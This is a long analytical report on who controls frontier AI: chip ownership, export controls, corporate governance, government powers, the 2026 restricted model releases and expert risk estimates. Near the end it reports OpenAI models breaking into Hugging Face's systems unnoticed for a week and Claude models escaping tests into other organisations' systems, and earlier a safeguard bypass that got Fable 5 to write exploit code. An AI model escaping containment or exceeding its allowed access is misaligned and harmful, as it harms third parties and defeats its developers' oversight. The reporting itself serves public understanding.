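A government that stole a frontier model would still need chips to run it, and a few American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Analysts estimate who owns the chips from customs data, company accounts and sales figures. Stock market filings provide a good deal of information about who owns the AI companies and who earns the profits. These records are a weaker guide to who would be in charge if one company built transformative AI, because some of the people with the most power over these companies own very little of them.

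### Who has the chips

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. These figures measure where the chips are, not who owns or uses them. An American company can own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese company.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google has about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and that three quarters of that comes from chips Google designed. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia's chips.

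Like Anthropic, OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses. The table uses two Epoch AI sources: *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for estimates of how much compute each developer was using, and *AI Chip Owners* for the main owners of the hardware. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
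|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | its parent company, SpaceX |

The five developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents. The world had roughly 22 million, so most AI compute was used for other things, as Epoch AI also concludes. Google and Meta, for example, use a lot of it to choose adverts and recommend videos. If Google's AI began to speed up its own improvement, Google could move chips from advertising to research. Anthropic in the same position would have to rent more chips, possibly from Google.

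China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, only a little more than OpenAI alone was using. Broadcom shipped the same amount of computing power in Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. New capacity is doubling every nine months, so being able to buy this year's chips matters more than having owned the old ones.

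### The companies that make them

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using lithography machines from ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced kind. Each chip also needs stacks of very fast memory, which come mostly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. China is trying to make competitive AI chips by itself, which requires replacing all of these companies with domestic ones.

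China's best hope in AI chips is Huawei, which will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Huawei's chips will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced chip-printing machines and fits only half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC.

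Memory is a more urgent problem for Huawei, which has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. If it had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

These comparisons use the chips' rated computing speed. Some AI work depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, and customers who can get Huawei's newest chip may get as much memory speed per dollar as they would from Nvidia's.

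### How export controls reach a chip

Anyone sending an advanced AI chip to China needs a licence from the US Commerce Department. This applies even if the chip has never been in the United States, because American law also covers foreign chips made with American technology, including those already built into servers abroad. The department introduced these restrictions in October 2022 and tightened them a year later.

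Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. China bought almost $18 billion worth of one of them, the H20, before the United States restricted it too in April 2025. In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow sales of the much better H200 to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia could ship at most half as many to China as it sold to American customers for use in the United States, and each chip bound for China had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips.

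The Chinese government then held up many of the sales. The United States cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but they pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese chips and reportedly worried that the American ones had hidden vulnerabilities. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 when Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

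Chinese companies could also use advanced chips by renting them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that these countries became some of the largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. The November rule restricting such rentals applies to data centres worldwide. It requires a licence once a data centre gives Chinese-owned companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough for a small business but far too little to train a frontier model.

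The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The Commerce Department had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a new law to cover it (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The department now maintains that it always had the authority to regulate such rentals.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling the authorities detect. Trade records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The weights of leading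 Chinese models also contain numerical patterns suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Nvidia chips, according to a study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

The controls have probably left Chinese companies much shorter of chips than they would otherwise be, since those companies spent so much on the H20 when it was the best chip they could legally buy. The size of the effect is uncertain because Beijing has also been turning chips away. The controls have clearly not stopped Chinese models from staying only a few months behind American ones.

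### Who could dismiss the chief executive

Directors normally hire and fire a company's chief executive, so whoever chooses the directors usually has the final say. At Meta this is Mark Zuckerberg, who owns about 13% of the shares but has 61% of the votes, according to Porcaro's *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026). If Meta's directors voted to dismiss him, he could replace them.

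Alphabet, Google's parent company, also has special shares with ten votes each. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of these and together have about half of all votes. If they agreed, they could almost certainly replace the board, and through it the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Elon Musk is in a stronger position than Pichai. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that SpaceX, the parent of xAI, concentrated power with Musk when it listed its shares. Its directors would therefore presumably struggle to remove him.

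Dario Amodei of Anthropic has weaker formal protection. The company's seven founders hold a special share with more votes than all the other shareholders combined, but they decide by majority how to use it, and they can't use it to elect a majority of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees, elects that majority. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they can choose directors who will.

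The trust has never tested this power against a chief executive who wanted to stay. Anthropic's founders also have a role in choosing directors. Because the trust controls most of the board, stock exchange rules exempt the company from having an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has put Amodei's sister Daniela, a co-founder and the company's president, on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

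A non-profit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and appoints all its directors, who can dismiss Sam Altman. An earlier board had the legal right to dismiss him and did so in November 2023. But Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares, put so much pressure on the company that Altman was back within five days, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

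Nvidia is a contrasting case because it has no special voting shares. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who had led the company for its whole 33-year history, resigned on 12 November 2026 after disclosures about his personal conduct, and that the board accepted unanimously and ruled out his return.

In China, formal control matters less because the state can overrule owners without buying a stake. On paper, the boards of Alibaba and Tencent can replace their chief executives, while DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has owned most of the company, so other shareholders have not been able to remove him. But Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to explain how many H200s they wanted, and considered making them buy Chinese chips as well. Officials can also act against individuals.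 After Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators in 2020, officials stopped the share listing of its affiliate Ant Group days before it was due. Ma later gave up control of Ant. The Communist Party could probably force out the head of any Chinese AI developer, although nobody outside it can say how readily it would.

### What the US government could take

The American government can also override owners, though the courts limit it more. The Constitution lets it take private property, including company shares, if it pays just compensation. Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million ordinary shares worth $2 each. The government could take them all for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and choose the directors.

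The government could take every ordinary share in Anthropic, for about $1.4 trillion at the valuation the company was seeking before its November listing, and still lose every general shareholder vote by 49.9% to 50.1%. It could instead take only the trust's share and the founders' share. Neither carries any claim on the company's profits, so Porcaro thinks the compensation might be far below the company's value.

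No court has ruled on anything quite like this. Shareholders would sue and could argue that the president needed permission from Congress, as the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 after President Truman seized the country's steel mills. Many of Anthropic's engineers might also leave. That could ruin an ordinary technology company, but the government would have the weights, and a transformative model might be able to do much of the engineers' work.

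The Defense Production Act would let the government use a company's products without owning the company. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and it allows the president to make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Ordering access to an existing model would be fairly simple, but an order for a version without safeguards would be more doubtful. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could argue that a model without safeguards was a different product. The original Act also included a power to seize property, but Congress let that lapse in 1953.

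These powers go further than the export-control order that shut down Fable 5, but they are slower and easier to fight in court. A government in a hurry might threaten to use them and hope the company gives in.

### Do the owners keep the gains?

Inventors usually keep very little of what their inventions are worth. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. They kept about 7% at first, but competition eroded their extra profits by about 20% a year. If an invention is worth $100 a year to society forever, its inventor gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and so on, for a total of about $35.

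AI could be different if rivals can't compete those profits away. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described several advantages that could leave the market with very few sellers. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs relatively little, so the company with the most customers can spread the cost of training most widely. One model can also do many kinds of work, and its owner can learn from how customers use it. They also worried about companies that operate at several levels of the industry. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and rents it computers. But the paper found fierce competition between the leading developers at the time.

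Nvidia already keeps a far larger share of the value it creates than Nordhaus's 2.2%. In the three months to 25 October 2026, it made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If that profit were 2.2% of the value created, Nvidia's products would be worth about $12 trillion a year, or around a tenth of world output. Even at Nordhaus's initial 7%, they would be worth nearly $4 trillion a year. AI almost certainly isn't worth that much to its users yet.

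This is a snapshot, though, whereas Nordhaus's figure covers the whole life of an invention. Nvidia's profits come from companies buying chips now in the hope of earning money later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on data centres and other equipment this year. If AI earns these companies less than they hope, their shareholders will have paid for much of Nvidia's profit.

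Anthropic keeps much less of its revenue than Nvidia, whose net profit was 56% of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The loss included a $2 billion charge for matching charitable donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of roughly 8% of revenue, about the same as in the previous quarter.

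A shortage of chips explains much of the difference. Demand for the output of AI models has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it has been growing three- or fourfold. Anthropic ran short of computing capacity and had to buy $5 billion worth quickly, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It has also promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, nearly all on compute. More than half will go to Broadcom, Google, SpaceX and Amazon.

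Competition between developers also holds down Anthropic's profits. When an open-weight model matches a frontier model within four months, customers can lose much of their reason to pay extra for the frontier model. The developer's advantage then shrinks far faster than the 20% a year that Nordhaus found. A developer can still do well by releasing something better every few months. Anthropic's existing customers have been spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Being a few months ahead seems to bring in a lot of revenue, though some of the difference must come from the chips Chinese companies can't get and the models they give away.

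A company with a transformative model that nobody could match would be in a better position than Anthropic is now. It could charge customers nearly as much as the model's work was worth to them, or stop selling the model and compete with them directly. It would still depend on chip suppliers, at least until it could design and make its own chips, and those suppliers could demand a larger share of the profits.

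The owners of the winning company might not keep everything either. Anthropic's founders, for example, have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. That would reduce their wealth but not their votes, because their special share gives them control whatever else they own.

### Influence without ownership

Huang had political influence that a list of Nvidia's shareholders would not have shown. Before he resigned, he spent months lobbying for permission to sell better chips to China and built a close relationship with Trump. Nvidia got that permission for the H200, but Trump never agreed to sales of its newer Blackwell chips.

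Spending on lobbying is easier to trace. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent $11 million on it in 2025, more than ten times as much as in 2023, according to Mother Jones (2026). Meta spent more than America's three largest oil and gas companies combined. These sums are tiny for such companies, and the figures can't show which decisions the money changed.

Almost no public records cover the use of unreleased models. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training rather than to serving customers. Outsiders can't see which employees may use the strongest internal models, how many copies they can run or who checks their requests. A manager with access to those models could have more practical power over the technology than a shareholder with a billion dollars in stock.

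## What companies and governments did with restricted models in 2026

In 2026, AI companies and the American government began deciding, model by model, who could use the most capable AI. None of these models was transformative, but the same people would probably decide who could use one that was.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations. The model could do most kinds of work, but it was exceptionally good at finding zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Criminals could use this ability as easily as defenders could. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary, and explained that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

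Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside organisations that joined at the start: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

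This was a sensible list for protecting as many computers as possible, but it meant that some of the world's richest companies got the model first. Several of them, including Google, compete with Anthropic in AI, and a company trying to keep its whole advantage to itself would be unlikely to give them early access. However, the partners were supposed to use the model for defensive security work, while Anthropic's own staff had no such limit, as far as outsiders know. The staff had a version of the model to themselves for six weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic shared it only with partners for the next nine weeks.

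By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that checking, reporting and fixing the flaws had become harder than finding them. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The European Commission also had to negotiate for access, and confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on 1 June, according to PPC Land.

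Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so it was offering defenders only a head start. That estimate was, if anything, slightly too long, since GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks after about five months.

In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic may have been careful in its earlier statement, but outsiders could not have used that statement to predict when the restriction would end.

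OpenAI introduced a cybersecurity model in mid-April and planned to give the next one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a broader group than the 50 or so organisations Anthropic had given access to (Dataconomy, 2026).

### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government such a model up to 30 days before any other outside partner got it, and could choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly did not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing AI.

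Ten days later, the Commerce Department instead sent Anthropic a letter imposing a licence requirement under export-control law. Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same code, including much weaker ones already on sale. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that export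 controls were a last resort after the government had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it was responding to a serious danger.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. But Anthropic had switched the models off on the evening of the directive, long before a court could have ruled.

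On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. It later lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

Around this time, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for the government's testing and research. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and restrict Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Some of these promises continued work the two were already doing. Still, the government came out of the dispute with better access to future models, even though its order could only stop people from using a model.

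Anthropic also added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it refused more of programmers' harmless requests.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished rules

On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only around 20 companies, at the government's request but without an order. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* mentions only that OpenAI had shared their names with the government. OpenAI said such restrictions should not become normal because they kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

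*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, describes the government's treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. That threat was probably part of the reason OpenAI agreed to limit its release. But a source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026), so it might have accepted some limits anyway.

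Critics on the right also thought the voluntary system had become compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6. In early August, the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing new models, but it still hadn't published the framework by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the public didn't know which models it covered.

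Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. It also imagines one that approves a company's model and holds back a competitor's because the president's family had invested in the first company. There is no public evidence that either has happened. The think tank accepts that a president may need to stop a dangerous release, and wants Congress to allow this temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic objected to how the government had blocked Fable 5, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open legal process.

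Foreign governments had a different complaint. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could turn AI off overnight, it would hurt both the economies relying on American AI and the companies selling it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the United States cannot switch off Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, while Fable 5 was unavailable. A French company that downloaded them could keep using the model whatever Washington or Beijing later decided, though it would still need chips and might face legal risks.

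### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the armed forces use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The designation effectively barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology.

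The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

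The appeals court's reasoning is a problem for anyone who hopes AI companies will restrain governments. If a supplier can stop an army from spying on citizens, it may also be able to interfere with their defence, which generals have good reason to worry about. But if no supplier may keep any such influence, protection against misuse has to come from the law and the people giving the orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted contracts to provide some of that protection, to make a coup harder.

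Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon could buy. OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic. If only one company had a transformative model, a government would find it harder to replace its supplier, and so would gain more by forcing the company to give in.

### New limits and the September accord

By the end of September, OpenAI and Google had both restricted powerful new models because of their hacking abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections. Futurum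 Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that it went first to a limited set of organisations and that the public version would not build working demonstrations of attacks. OpenAI planned to offer the model's fuller hacking abilities later, through a programme for trusted users.

On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, but limited access to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google also volunteered to give the government early access. It planned a wider release after getting feedback from these first users.

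Anthropic's restrictions had become narrower by November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, with different test scores only on tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On one test of scientific research, for example, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Vetted security teams and biologists could apply for Mythos, at about a third of the price per word that Anthropic had charged for Mythos Preview. An ordinary business missed very little unless it worked in cybersecurity or biology, so this arrangement was much less exclusive than keeping the whole model inside the company.

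The day before Google's announcement, Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised controls on how their models behave, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* points out that the accord contains no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use.

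All four promises are about whether a model does what the company intends. None limits who may use the model or what its owner may intend. An auditor could therefore find no fault with an AI that obeyed the company's chief executive perfectly. The board committee might object to the chief executive's plans, but Meta's chief executive can replace the board.

### Do safety rules favour the largest companies?

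*Incumbent Advantage*, an essay published on Substack, argues that the companies signed the accord to protect themselves from competition. All six already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress turned the accord into law, smaller developers and those releasing open-weight models would have to build all of this from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also accused the leading companies of using safety rules to lock out competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported exempting businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue from a California safety law.

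With an exemption like this, much of the charge no longer applies. An audit costs very little next to training a frontier model, so a rule that covered only frontier models would rarely keep a competitor out. Open-weight developers would have a harder time, because they can publish a frontier model while earning little from it, and they can't add safeguards to copies that other people have already downloaded.

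*Incumbent Advantage* also criticizes the accord for asking for less than the companies had publicly demanded. If they had wanted to keep out competitors, the accord would do little to help them. The restrictions of 2026 had so far hurt the leading companies most, because the government had held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 while cheaper models stayed on sale. A secret approval process could still favour large companies, because they can afford to keep staff in Washington who know the officials involved.

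### Keeping models inside the company

By late November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing keeping future frontier models for internal use only, a much stronger restriction. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many of them no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

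Events earlier in the year support Anthropic on this point. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI didn't find out for a week. One was an unreleased model that OpenAI has never publicly named, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI deactivated it, stopped training new models for two weeks and isolated its testing environments better. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems. Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but it can still do harm while its developer tests or uses it.

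Keeping a model internal would also give a company an advantage over competitors, who couldn't buy or distil the model it was using to design the next one. The staff who favour this may be thinking only about safety, and may be right that a public release would be worse, but the company would still gain the same advantage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also stop releasing new frontier models to the public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

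The three measures affect Anthropic's lead differently. The delay in training gives competitors time to catch up, though forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The pause in releases costs Anthropic revenue but could leave it as the only user of its best models. Only the 14-day wait is aimed at the company's own use of a finished model. If the public had to wait three months for a model, Anthropic's researchers would still have it to themselves for two and a half months.

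### What one year in one country leaves open

Companies and the government closed access within hours or days when they wanted to. They could do this because the models ran only on computers the developers owned or rented, which wouldn't be true of open-weight models.

Switching off Fable 5 also did fairly little harm to anyone except Anthropic, because Anthropic's older models stayed on sale and competitors had models that were nearly as good. By the time officials wanted to switch off a transformative model, it might be running hospitals, banks and much of the government, with nothing else able to take over. Officials might then be too afraid of the damage to use their veto, and the model's owner would know that. But a government that saw the model as a threat to its own survival might accept enormous damage to stop it.

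Nobody openly defied an order in these cases. Anthropic complied with the export controls while disputing them, and sued the Pentagon. It had a valuable business to protect, and the police and courts could still enforce the law against it. A company whose AI had made it much stronger than its government might not comply. The government also didn't try to take a model for its exclusive use, so there is no evidence of how the courts or the company's engineers would respond.

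Almost all of these events also happened under one American president, whose administration was unusually hostile to one of the companies. Another administration might have published its rules or acted more slowly. China's government could presumably close access at least as fast, but China has fewer courts and newspapers that could reveal it. Even in the United States, the public knows mainly about restrictions that companies announced or customers noticed. If a company quietly gave a few officials sole access to an unreleased model, no customer would lose access, so the public might not find out.

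## Expert estimates of the risk

Nobody has ever gained lasting control of the whole world, so we can't estimate how likely that is from how often it has happened, as we can with coups. Some researchers have instead asked experts for their judgement, and others have published their own estimates. These estimates are forecasts, unlike Sytsma's simulated shares.

### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

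Respondents needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The researchers emailed people on their own list, asked them to suggest colleagues, and let others volunteer. Of the 826 people they invited from the list or on a colleague's suggestion, 163 completed the survey.

For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments took no new precautions, and once assuming that they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

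"Power centralization" came fourth for average severity, with 3.47 out of 5. It was just behind dangerous AI capabilities, racing between developers or states, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, which all scored 3.49. On average, the experts gave power centralization an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm without new precautions and 11% with them. They expected precautions to help more against racing, where the chance fell from about 17% to 7%. One participant called power centralization perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

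All the experts also picked the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own field. Power centralization was the second most common choice, picked by 23.5% of them, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone had picked at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk.

The experts agreed more about who would be vulnerable than about how severe the harm would be. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. By that standard, the panel agreed that people who use AI are extremely vulnerable to power centralization. The researchers didn't apply this test to severity, but experts differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was, and power centralization was among the risks with more disagreement.

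The 95% confidence interval around the 18% runs from 12% to 25%, which indicates roughly how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that such experts generally worry too much or too little.

### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

The 18% applies to a much broader risk than a world dictatorship. The experts were rating the risk that power and resources gather in the hands of those with access to powerful AI, and that inequality grows. The harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or led to global democratic collapse or lasting authoritarian rule.

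These outcomes differ greatly in size. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, and Nvidia currently makes that much profit in about five months. An expert could therefore give power centralization a high number while expecting only an expensive monopoly. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

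The format may also have pushed the numbers up, because people asked to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in every box, including the last one, for catastrophe. Even with precautions, all 24 risks got at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Without precautions, 18 got at least 10%. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their results this way, since the panel never estimated the combined chance and one catastrophe could make others more likely.

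### The chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control

In the post *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

Someone who gave superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of succeeding if it did, would multiply the 23% by 0.8 and 0.5 to get about 9%. If either assumption is false, there may be no superintelligence to seize power with, or the AI may not obey anyone.

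nonplus estimates the chance of each route to such control and adds the routes together. Adding is reasonable here because only one group can end up in control of the future. If an autocrat had a 10% chance of getting there, and a democratic leader had a 10% chance if the autocrat failed, the total would be 19%. The 24 risks in the Delphi study are different because several of them could happen at once.

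The estimates come partly from intuition and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitions. Breaking a judgement into parts can expose a forgotten obstacle, but it doesn't make the parts accurate. Suppose a route has four steps that must all succeed. Raising the chance of each step from 50% to 70% raises the chance of the whole route from 6% to 24%. Two sensible people could easily differ by 20 percentage points on every step, and nonplus says the ranges are wide.

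### Why heads of government carry most of the risk

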